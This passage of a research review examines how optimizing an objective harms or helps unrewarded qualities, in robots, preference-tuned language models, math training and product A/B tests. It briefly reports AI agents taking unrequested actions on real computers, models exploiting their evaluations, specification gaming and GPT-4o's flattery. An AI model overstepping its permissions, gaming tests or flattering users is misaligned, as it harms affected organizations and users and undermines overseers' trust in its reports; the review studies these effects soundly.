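Damage during learning doesn't matter in a simulation, but it would matter for a robot that learns in the real world. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring such damage. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes 18 test environments in which a simple point robot, a car or a four-legged robot must reach a place, press a button or push a box. The environments may also contain danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The task reward doesn't account for any of these. A separate cost signal equals 1 on every step when the robot does something unsafe.

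Constrained methods train the agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit, here 25 per 1,000-step episode. The Lagrangian methods in the table do this with a penalty that grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks once it complies. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new penalty at every update. The figures are percentages of PPO's results, averaged over all 18 environments.

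| Method | Task reward | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost over the whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO, reward only | 109 | 113 | 100 |
| CPO | 78 | 59 | 65 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 33 | 2 | 27 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 24 | 3 | 25 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly removed the excess cost but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. The loss depended on the robot. TRPO with the penalty kept 57% of PPO's reward with the point robot but 5% with the four-legged robot. The four-legged robot could learn to walk without a constraint, and simpler robots could learn to be safe, but these algorithms struggled to teach the four-legged robot both at once. Much of the loss therefore comes from the training methods rather than from safety itself. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that better results may be possible.

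The last column shows how much damage the robots did while learning. Even the safest methods had about a quarter of PPO's total cost, which includes costs within the permitted limit. Algorithms of this type do not store past experience, so they must keep having unsafe encounters to learn about them.

Ray and colleagues recorded reward and cost throughout training, which gives a dose-response curve for each run, but the averages above cover only the end of training or the total over it. *GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym into a broader platform for comparing safe reinforcement learning algorithms under the same conditions. Researchers could also use it to test whether damage rises with training, by averaging the curves for agents trained on reward alone.

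### Shaking robots

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may move a robot to the right place by switching its motors back and forth many times a second. The resulting shaking can be seen and heard, and it can waste power, overheat motors and break hardware. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) point out in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* that nothing in standard reinforcement learning accounts for smoothness.

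They reproduced the problem in a toy task with a single number to control. At each step the agent receives the gap between the current value and the target, then chooses an amount to add to the current value. The ideal amount equals the gap, but the agents learned something close to an on-off switch. If the gap is 0.3 and the agent can only add or subtract 1, it adds 1 and overshoots by 0.7, then subtracts 1 and is 0.3 short again, and repeats this forever.

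This shaking doesn't bring the agent any closer to its target, so the agent isn't trading smoothness for performance. Mysore and colleagues think that agents develop the habit early in training and can't unlearn it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's shared-resource argument fits neither this case nor the unsafe database queries well.

Mysore and colleagues' remedy, CAPS, leaves the reward unchanged and adds two penalties to the controller's training. One applies when consecutive actions differ greatly, and the other when similar situations lead to very different actions. They tested CAPS with four algorithms on four simulated tasks, training 11 agents for each combination. It produced smoother control in all 16 combinations. Its effect on reward varied, as the results for one algorithm, TD3, show.

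| Task | Reward without → with CAPS | Roughness without → with CAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −153 → −173 | 43.9 → 5.9 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 271 → 270 | 37.9 → 16.7 |
| Reaching with an arm | −6.5 → −6.3 | 5.7 → 4.6 |
| Walking on four legs | 3,088 → 3,872 | 9.1 → 7.9 |

Smoother control cost some reward on the pendulum and almost none on the lander. The gain in walking is within the variation between runs.

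An earlier controller followed its commands decently in simulation, but on a real drone it overheated the motors, shortened flights and sometimes made the drone unflyable. Controllers trained with CAPS used almost 80% less power and were 96% smoother.

The 80% reduction in power use compares a direct penalty on the controller's actions with an earlier reward that already included smoothness, so it does not measure the harm of leaving smoothness out. Mysore and colleagues report that a simple reward without CAPS had failed to produce drones that were safe to fly, which is clearer evidence of the harm, but they give no power figure for that case. The failure was also worse on hardware than in simulation, so a developer who looked only at simulated flights could have underestimated it.

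Developers of walking robots and robot arms now commonly subtract penalties for motor torque, energy use and sudden changes of action from the task reward, and an energy penalty can help a robot find an efficient gait. However, *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that CAPS, a smoothing method, could make a controller too sluggish to follow its target. CAPS scored −18.6 and −20.7 on two tracking tests, while a variant designed to reduce zigzagging scored better, at −14.3 and −14.2.

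### Language-model agents on real computers

Language-model agents can delete files, change settings and send messages, so they can cause side effects on any system they can reach. In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents took unrequested actions on real computers. Some of these actions affected other organizations.

These disclosures cannot show whether agents are becoming more or less careful. Suppose agents perform 1 million tasks in January and cause 4 incidents, then perform 10 million tasks in June and cause 12. The number of incidents would triple, but the rate would fall from 4 to 1.2 per million tasks. The rate could also change because people gave the agents harder tasks or wider permissions. To isolate the effect of training, developers would have to test checkpoints of one model on the same tasks with the same permissions.

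They would also need a baseline for each task. On a working computer, programs update themselves, log files grow and colleagues edit shared documents. A comparison with the starting state would attribute all these changes to the agent, as it did in the sushi restaurant. The equivalent of SafeLife's test would be to run two copies of the same machine, one with the agent and one without, and list the differences that the task did not require.

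*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* includes small versions of such tests. It rewrites the safety problems of five gridworlds, including the box in the corner, as office and software tasks such as migrating a database and handling support tickets. Each problem has a known safe solution, so researchers can count safe runs as well as harmful ones.

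## Objectives that left omitted qualities intact or improved them

Optimizing an objective can also leave omitted qualities intact or improve them. Facebook's ranking showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did, and the early steps of outcome-only training made small reasoning models easier to monitor. It is easier to see how this happens in walking robots, because researchers can add or remove one reward term at a time.

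### Gaits that nobody rewarded

Horses walk, trot or gallop depending on their speed, and engineers often program such gaits into four-legged robots. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether gaits would appear without programming if the robot had to save energy. They trained controllers for the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram robot, in simulation with this reward:

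reward = survival bonus − 20 × speed error − penalties for drifting and turning − 0.04 × motor power

The survival bonus is 20 times the target speed. A robot that stands still therefore gets zero reward, because the penalty for its speed error cancels the bonus. It can get more only by moving at close to the target speed, and using less power increases the reward further. The reward does not depend on when each foot touches the ground.

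Fu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each of three speeds, and each controller learned a different gait. The table compares each one's energy use with that of a standard controller programmed to use the same gait.

| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per meter, learned | Energy per meter, programmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
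| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

Fu and colleagues used none of the usual hand-designed penalties, but motor torque, sudden changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and action size all fell during training as a by-product of saving energy. A real A1 robot moved with the same gaits.

Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet rapidly, another case of the shaking described earlier. Training with the energy term on flat ground instead of slightly bumpy ground produced unstable gaits in all ten runs. The result therefore depended on the training terrain as well as the reward.

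Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, trained one controller for all speeds and rewarded low energy use per distance traveled. On a real Unitree Go1, it walked at low speeds, trotted at medium ones and, above about 1.7 m/s, switched to a trot with all four feet briefly off the ground. With no energy reward, the robot bounced at every speed. With the energy reward weighted 50% above the best setting, the simulated robot stopped moving when told to go faster than 1.9 m/s. Their reward also discouraged collisions, tilting and rapid actions, so this study is weaker evidence about omitted smoothness than the 2021 one.

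A later replication found a benefit on the real robot that had not appeared in simulation. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for the Unitree Go2 on rough ground, with 12 training runs for each main version. An energy penalty cut the energy used per metre by 76% and changed the gait from a bound to a trot. In simulation, the robot without the penalty coped with harder terrain. On a real course with two platforms and a ramp, the robot without the penalty failed all five trials, while the robot with it succeeded in four. The bounding robot spent about a quarter of its time with no foot on the ground, so small timing errors could tip it over.

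Kordos and colleagues' robot trotted at every speed they tested, so they did not reproduce the change of gait with speed. They suggest the cause may be a penalty on energy per second instead of energy per meter.

Saving energy may not be the only reason to change gait. In *DeepTransition*, Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2023) found that switching from a walk to a trot on flat ground reduced both energy use and instability. When their robot had to cross gaps, it switched from a trot to a pronk, a jump with all four feet together. That change improved its ability to avoid falls but not its energy use or the peak forces on its legs. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) reports that a robot's gait also changed with the quantity it had to minimize. The energy objective produced gentle, natural gaits because these happen to use little energy, and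 another objective could favor different ones.

### General skills after preference tuning

Researchers call the loss of general abilities during preference tuning the alignment tax. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured it in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters by averaging accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense. Small models lost accuracy after tuning. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when the prompt contained only the question, and did as well as before when it also contained worked examples. Since the examples removed the gain, the tuned models may mostly have become better at understanding what a bare question asked for.

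*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that models lost more of their skills as the reward rose. Averaging the model's weights from before and after tuning gave the best trade-off between reward and lost skills.

The choice of training algorithm can also change the loss. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against the same reward model with two algorithms, RLOO and their own CFPO. The two algorithms differ in how they limit each update. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one, in an answer that training favors. RLOO gives no further credit once r passes a limit such as 1.2, but does not pull r back if it overshoots. CFPO subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the change. With a limit of 1.2 and an answer whose advantage is 1, the credit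 is

r − 2.5 × (r − 1)²

This is 1.1 at r = 1.2, 0.88 at r = 1.5 and −0.5 at r = 2, so a large jump produces a net loss.

| Version | Preference test (Arena-Hard) | Following exact instructions (IFEval) | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 6.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| RLOO | 21.8 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| RLOO, no KL penalty | 22.1 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 20.1 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 22.5 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

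The preference scores are similar, but the model lost 12% to 16% of its starting average on the general tests under RLOO and only 4% to 5% under CFPO. Answers also grew longer under RLOO and stayed about the same length under CFPO. The score on one set of science questions still fell from 52.5 to 43.2 under CFPO, while broad knowledge hardly changed under either algorithm. The comparison covers one fairly small model, and Çağatan and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

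The link Bai and colleagues found between model size and retention has not held up in general. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters further training in law or medicine and tested them on 28 benchmarks. They found no consistent effect of size, but all seven models had already had instruction training, whereas Bai and colleagues compared tuned models with raw ones. DPO did less damage than training on example answers, and partly restored lost abilities when applied after it.

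Thede and colleagues also show that an ordinary benchmark can miss a loss. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test but 16.4% lower on multilingual robustness. Separating the training stages also helps show where a loss occurred. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a model's average on six benchmarks fell by 0.071 over the whole process, but the preference stage accounted for only 0.008. Half of the data in that stage was general preference examples, which probably helped the model keep its skills.

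Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tracked three skills of a 4-billion-parameter model as DPO widened the gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. Across eight training runs, accuracy fell by 0.6 points at extracting facts from financial filings, 3.5 points at writing requests to software tools, and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. Most of the 30-point loss occurred while the score gap was between 1 and 3, although the gap eventually reached about 7. Yuan also found that a scorer requiring exact wording understated extraction accuracy partway through training, at 62% instead of 99%, because the model had shortened "Item 1" to "1".

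### Training on mathematics alone

Reinforcement learning on math problems rewards only correct answers, so every other ability is an omitted quality. Researchers usually test the same model on subjects the training never covered, before and after training.

The gains from math training are largest for abilities close to math. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that models trained on math beat their base model on logic and science questions as well as math. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), average puzzle scores rose from 9.07 to 24.08 or 21.13, depending on the math data, but coding got worse. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) tested two small models for the same kind of loss and found that math training improved both general reasoning and coding. The two studies used different models and training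 data, so it remains unclear whether coding usually suffers.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) tracked accuracy step by step while training a 4-billion-parameter model on math, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved math. Science improved somewhat after training on other subjects, but logic and puzzles barely improved unless the model was trained on them directly. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) likewise found good transfer to other math tests and limited transfer to code, science and logic.

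Abilities that involve little reasoning mostly held up rather than improved. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared two ways of training on math alone and found that reinforcement learning damaged these abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did.

Some of the apparent transfer may come from better instruction following. A base model often fails a test because it doesn't follow the rules, and any training that teaches it to follow them will raise its scores. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, the base model scored 1.05% on a number puzzle partly because it often failed to use every number exactly once. A fairer test of transfer would start from a model that already follows instructions well.

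Çağatan and colleagues also trained models on math until the training broke down, measuring pressure by how many times the algorithm reused each batch of answers. The standard algorithm became unstable at about 8 uses and collapsed at 16 in most configurations. CFPO, which had kept more skills in preference tuning, stayed stable for longer but also broke down at 16 uses for two of the three model sizes. At lower pressure, models trained with CFPO left answers unfinished or wrote in the wrong language more often than those trained with the standard algorithm.

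### Stated confidence

Outcome-only training does not reward accurate statements of confidence, such as "I am 70% sure". *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) nevertheless found that reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning counterparts on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings. They did so even on knowledge questions, which the two kinds of model answered about equally accurately. The study attributes the gain to slow thinking, in which a model tries alternatives, checks its work and adjusts its confidence.

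That finding is compatible with the evidence that reinforcement learning leaves small models overconfident. The 36 comparisons measured stated confidence rather than probabilities, and used finished models that may differ in more than their reward. A model can also judge its answers well and still guess when a question has no answer.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that calibration error rose modestly in small models when their reasoning passed 10,000 tokens, but stayed lower in DeepSeek-R1. Answers were also less accurate when reasoning was long, perhaps because hard questions take longer, so the study can't show that length itself caused the error.

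Ordinary reasoning training also leaves room to improve calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) added training for confidence before and after thinking. Before thinking, confidence should match the model's chance of solving the question, such as 62.5% if it succeeds in 10 of 16 attempts. After thinking, it should reflect whether the particular answer is correct. This training improved calibration without a substantial loss of task performance, but it did so by making calibration part of the objective.

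### Testing four explanations

An omitted quality can improve because it helps the system reach its objective. This explanation fits the robots best, since trotting at 0.9 m/s uses less energy than walking or bouncing, and each gait that Fu and colleagues programmed used the least energy within some range of speeds. It may also apply to reasoning models, because checking an answer raises both accuracy and the model's ability to recognize its own errors. An omitted quality can get worse when it no longer helps the system reach its objective. When Kordos and colleagues removed the limits on motor torque and speed, the robot exploited flaws in the simulator and exceeded at least one limit in more than half of its steps. Raising the weight on energy use also gradually reduced the difficulty of the terrain the robot could cross.

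The system may also still have spare resources, so raising the objective takes nothing from the omitted qualities yet. A large language model might have enough spare capacity to learn a new manner without overwriting old skills. If so, larger models should lose less, but Thede and colleagues found no size effect, which counts against this explanation. Two copies of one model also lost very different amounts under RLOO and CFPO, although RLOO may have used more capacity for the same gain. Continued optimization should eventually exhaust the spare capacity, and losses should then grow. Yuan's 30-point loss fits this poorly because most of it came early.

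A penalty can preserve skills by tying the tuned model to a good starting point, in which case removing the penalty should increase the loss of skills. When Çağatan and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, the loss rose from 12% to 16% for RLOO and from 4% to 5% for CFPO, so the penalty protected some skills but mattered less than the choice of algorithm. Yuan's training included a term that kept preferred answers likely, and sorting accuracy still collapsed, but there was no run without the term for comparison. A tie to the starting point cannot explain improvement beyond it, so it does not explain the gains in the robots or in the large models in 2022. The penalty also protects skills only while it keeps the model close to the starting point. Under a fixed penalty, drift approaches a limit as training continues, but a developer who lowers the penalty, or keeps updating the reference model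 as DeepSeek did, lets the model drift further.

Gains in general capability might improve both the objective and the omitted quality. Security rose with capability across thirteen current coding models, and math training sometimes improved performance on logic problems and puzzles. This explanation fails for a quality that falls as the model becomes more capable, or improves when capability doesn't, and both have happened. Yao and colleagues' coding models passed more tests but wrote less secure programs after training on tests alone, and reasoning models stated their confidence better even on questions where they were no more accurate. Where capability is the cause, more optimization helps only as long as it keeps teaching the model something general.

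## How late damage is found and which cases are reported

Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking score that push down clickbait and other low-grade posts. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that after one month these users were more active by most measures and had seen about 0.4% more posts. A team that judged the experiment then would have dropped the quality terms, but after two years these users were less active than others.

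Detection lag is the time between when a quality starts to degrade and when someone notices. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, while the full loss from Pandora's extra ads took more than a year to appear. The lag is longer when the effect builds slowly, the test ends early, or nobody tracks the quality.

### Small early effects and short tests

According to a 2019 report on 13 organizations, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, most A/B tests in the industry run for two weeks or less. Suppose a change will eventually lower an omitted quality by 0.02 standard deviations, and half of that loss occurs in the first 30 days, which is the half-life workshop participants gave for some ranking effects. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a test needs roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect in each group.

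| Time since the change | Share of the final loss | Loss (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 25% | 0.005 | 640,000 |
| 30 days | 50% | 0.010 | 160,000 |
| 60 days | 75% | 0.015 | 71,000 |
| Fully developed | 100% | 0.020 | 40,000 |

The random error in a group's average shrinks only with the square root of the group's size, so detecting a loss a quarter as large just as reliably takes sixteen times as many people. A test with 40,000 people per group would detect the final loss 80% of the time, but the day-12 loss, which is a quarter as large, only about 11% of the time. The gain in clicks or revenue often arrives in full on the first day, so on day 12 the team weighs the full gain against a quarter of the final loss.

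Platforms often cannot add people to a test because many tests compete for the same traffic. Short tests also miss some losses, however many people take part. Subscribers who renew every 30 days may not cancel until the renewal date, and people who rarely open an app may never enter the test.

Effects on attitudes are especially hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper also came out of an industry workshop, report that ranking changes can alter how often people say they experienced something, such as harassment, but seldom move satisfaction, wellbeing or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect.

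A longer or larger test does not help detect damage to a quality that nobody measures. OpenAI had no metric for sycophancy when it A/B tested GPT-4o, so even a year-long test would not have produced a sycophancy score.

### Holdout groups

After launching a change, a company can keep a small random group of users on the old version and continue comparing them with everyone else. Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. Some companies also hold one group back from all of a team's launches for six to twelve months.

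A cumulative comparison can detect losses that no individual test could. Suppose a platform launches 50 changes, and each lowers satisfaction by 0.002 standard deviations. Detecting the effect of one change would take 4 million people per group. If the effects add up, the total loss is 0.1 standard deviations, which takes only 1,600 people per group to detect. However, the comparison doesn't show which of the 50 changes caused the loss.

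Holdouts can also provide evidence that an objective did not cause a suspected harm. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The rate of "marginally abusive" posts in their feed was about 8% higher than in the ranked feed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranking included terms for quality as well as predicted engagement, so the result reflects the whole ranking system, not engagement optimization alone.

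Companies run few holdouts because they are expensive to maintain and withhold improvements from some users. Teams usually reserve them for the most important launches and stop ordinary tests early when the effects are very large, so the long experiments that exist are unrepresentative. In many of them, engineers also keep updating the new version while the experiment runs.

Even a long comparison can mislead if it looks only at the people who remain. Suppose a new version drives away 2% of users and leaves everybody else's activity unchanged. Average activity per remaining user is the same, but total activity is down 2%. Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, describe changes that look good early and neutral later but still lose value overall because users leave. They propose estimating the lost value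 separately.

### Surrogate outcomes

Most companies instead predict the late result from an early measure, called a surrogate outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains when this works. The change must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, and the link between early and late outcomes must be the same in the new experiment as in the data used to estimate it.

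In a California job-training program, employment over the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. Such estimates require the whole effect to pass through the early measures. Researchers usually cannot test this condition because their experimental data lack the late outcome and their other data don't record who received the treatment.

The Netflix study mentioned earlier for its 95% agreement is the best public test of surrogates in online products. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of data on 1,098 test versions to predict the average over 63 days. Launch decisions based on the early data would have included 65% of the versions that won on the full data, and 79% of the versions launched would have been winners on the full data.

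These figures imply that only about 96 of every 1,000 versions were winners after 63 days. Decisions based on the early data would have launched 62 of them, missed 34 and launched 17 others. Launching nothing would have agreed with the later decision about 90% of the time, so 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so some agreement was guaranteed. The stronger result is that these early decisions would never have launched a version that the full data showed to be significantly harmful.

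Zhang and colleagues also explain why companies end tests early. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to match the gains from two-month tests, but the shorter cycle could raise its testing capacity by up to 300%. Short tests are a sensible choice for a company that cares about its average gain, even if they occasionally miss a loss that develops slowly.

Medicine has the clearest examples of surrogates that failed. Irregular heartbeats are associated with cardiac deaths, so researchers used a drug's effect on heartbeats to predict its effect on deaths. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes trials in 1989 and 1992 in which treatment suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Another drug resolved shock faster in patients with severe sepsis but raised mortality. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox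 Risk* uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a surrogate correlates with the true outcome and improves under treatment, but the true outcome gets worse.

Facebook's quality-term experiment follows the same pattern, with activity in the first month as the surrogate and activity after two years as the outcome. Participants in the workshop warned that a surrogate works only for experiments of the same kind as those it was learned from, so one learned from notification tests may mislead in a ranking test.

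### Why reported losses look large

Publicly reported cases are a selected sample, and selection can strongly distort the overall picture. Suppose 100 omitted qualities change at random, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that about half fall and half rise. If people report only falls of more than 1.5 standard deviations, about seven reports appear, with an average fall of 1.9. A reader of those reports would infer a large general decline, although nothing changed on average.

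Changing the true average makes the problem clearer.

| True average change | Reports per 100 qualities | Average fall in the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| None | 7 | 1.9 |
| Fall of 0.5 | 16 | 2.0 |

Reported cases are almost equally severe whether omitted qualities are generally improving or generally getting worse. Only the number of reports helps distinguish these two possibilities, and only if the reader knows how many qualities people checked.

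In specification gaming, an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compiled a list of examples across reinforcement learning systems. The main weakness of such lists is that they don't count the agents that behaved well, so a list ten times as long could reflect more failures or more people looking for them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, applies the same caution to METR's reports of models exploiting their evaluations, treating them as examples rather than estimates of how common the behavior is.

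Experiments are also selectively published, though the selection is milder. This may partly explain why the early, mostly small trials of leaving social media found larger benefits than the large 2020 trial on Facebook.

### Why other losses never appear

Companies hold most of the data on their own products and choose what to publish. The best evidence of what they withhold comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quotes internal memos in which researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the company's algorithm weighted heavily. The Shorenstein Center (2023) at Harvard reviewed 19 studies from the same leak that bear on harm to young people. In these cases Facebook's staff had already found the problem, and the delay was in disclosing it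 outside the company.

Other leaked accounts describe fixes that Facebook set aside or limited. In April 2020, according to TIME, a Facebook team proposed reducing the reach of pages that spread recycled viral posts. Those pages accounted for 64% of misinformation views on pages but only 19% of all page views. After feedback from Mark Zuckerberg, the team set the plan aside for work with a "clearer integrity impact". BNN Bloomberg reports that one employee described promising fixes as "prematurely stifled or severely constrained". Haugen said staff dropped long-term improvements that could not show results within three to six months.

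A company can shelve a remedy without hiding the finding that prompted it, and may have sound reasons to prefer another project. All of this evidence comes from one company, and someone who copies documents to expose a problem will copy the ones about that problem. The leak therefore shows that Facebook had unpublished evidence of harm, but not what share of its research indicated harm.

Most academic studies check only what they set out to improve. Kadam reviewed 628 studies, published up to October 2026, of techniques for making AI-written code more readable, faster or more secure. Only 70 (11%) measured any of these qualities other than the one they targeted. The share was about the same in every family of techniques, including the 124 studies that changed a model's training (12%), and among peer-reviewed studies alone. The other 558 could not have found a loss or gain in an untargeted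 quality.

More studies measured correctness, 526 in all. Among 561 results in which a technique improved its target, Kadam found that correctness rose in 257, stayed the same in 51, varied between settings in 65 and fell in 27. Correctness was not reported for the other 161. The share with a clear fall is therefore 5% if correctness fell in none of the unreported results and 34% if it fell in all of them. The possible range is much wider for the other untargeted qualities, because nearly nine in ten studies do not report them.

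Kadam used a language model to extract these results and then reviewed them. In about a fifth of the cases checked, a second reader disagreed about whether the effect was good or bad, so the individual counts are approximate. The count of 70 depends less on this judgment.

### Overstated wins

The launch decision adds a bias known as the winner's curse. A team launches a version when its measured gain passes a threshold, and a lucky sample of users helps it pass. The measured gains of launched versions are therefore too high on average. The table uses the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the random error in the measurement.

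| True gain (standard errors) | Chance of passing | Average measured gain if it passes | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 52% | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 85% | 3.3 | 1.1 times |

Weak tests of small improvements exaggerate effects the most, and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that most improvements to mature products are small. They used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The unadjusted original results differed from the repeated ones by 0.13 percentage points on average. Pulling each estimate towards zero, by an amount learned from past experiments, reduced this error by 21%. Adding up only the significant results of many tests also inflates the total, according to earlier work by Lee and Shen summarized in *MUSE* (2025).

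The same selection that inflates gains in the launch record also makes losses look smaller. Suppose a team also tracks an omitted quality and blocks any version that lowers it by a statistically significant amount. A version with a true loss of one standard error passes 83% of the time, and the measured loss among such versions that pass averages only 0.7 standard errors.

A launch can be the right choice even if its gain was overstated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that how much a team loses by choosing wrongly depends on which version it picked, not on how well it estimated the gain. The overstatement matters when someone uses the recorded gain to judge whether a loss elsewhere was worth accepting.

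### Studies with protection against these biases

Some of the research already described has safeguards against selective reporting, such as the registered plan for the Bluesky experiment and the academics' final say over the 2020 election studies. The election studies published null results on polarization that an author looking for a striking finding might have left unpublished.

The safeguards are incomplete when the company still runs the platform. Meta, for example, made emergency changes to its ranking during the 2020 feed experiment. An analysis plan prevents researchers from choosing among results afterwards, but the study can still miss damage to a quality that nobody thought to include, and a three-month experiment can't detect effects that take two years to appear.

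Repeating tests on new samples, as at Meta, or sampling a company's past tests, like the 200 at Netflix, can counter selective reporting more directly, but both methods cover what the company already measures. No comparable set of results exists for omitted qualities in language models, although developers could build one by publishing the results for every quality they test at each release, including qualities that did not change.

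### The net bias

The published record probably exaggerates the typical loss because large losses are more likely to be reported. Where larger or more systematic studies exist, as with leaving Facebook or the reversal of test results at Netflix, the harm has usually looked smaller or rarer than the best-known cases suggest.

The record probably also understates how many losses occur, though this is less certain. In the example of 100 random changes, 50 qualities fell and only seven made the news. Most qualities in real systems are not measured, but some of those may have improved, as security did across current coding models.

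Reported cases probably make the average change in omitted qualities, counting gains as well as losses, look more harmful than it is. This judgment is weak, with perhaps a two-in-three chance of being right, because nobody has sampled omitted qualities at random. Slow losses in commercial products are the most likely exception, because short tests miss them, no single user can see them, and the company holds the data. Outsiders know about Facebook's two-year result only because a leaked document contained the early figures and Jeff Horwitz reported the later ones in a 2023 book.
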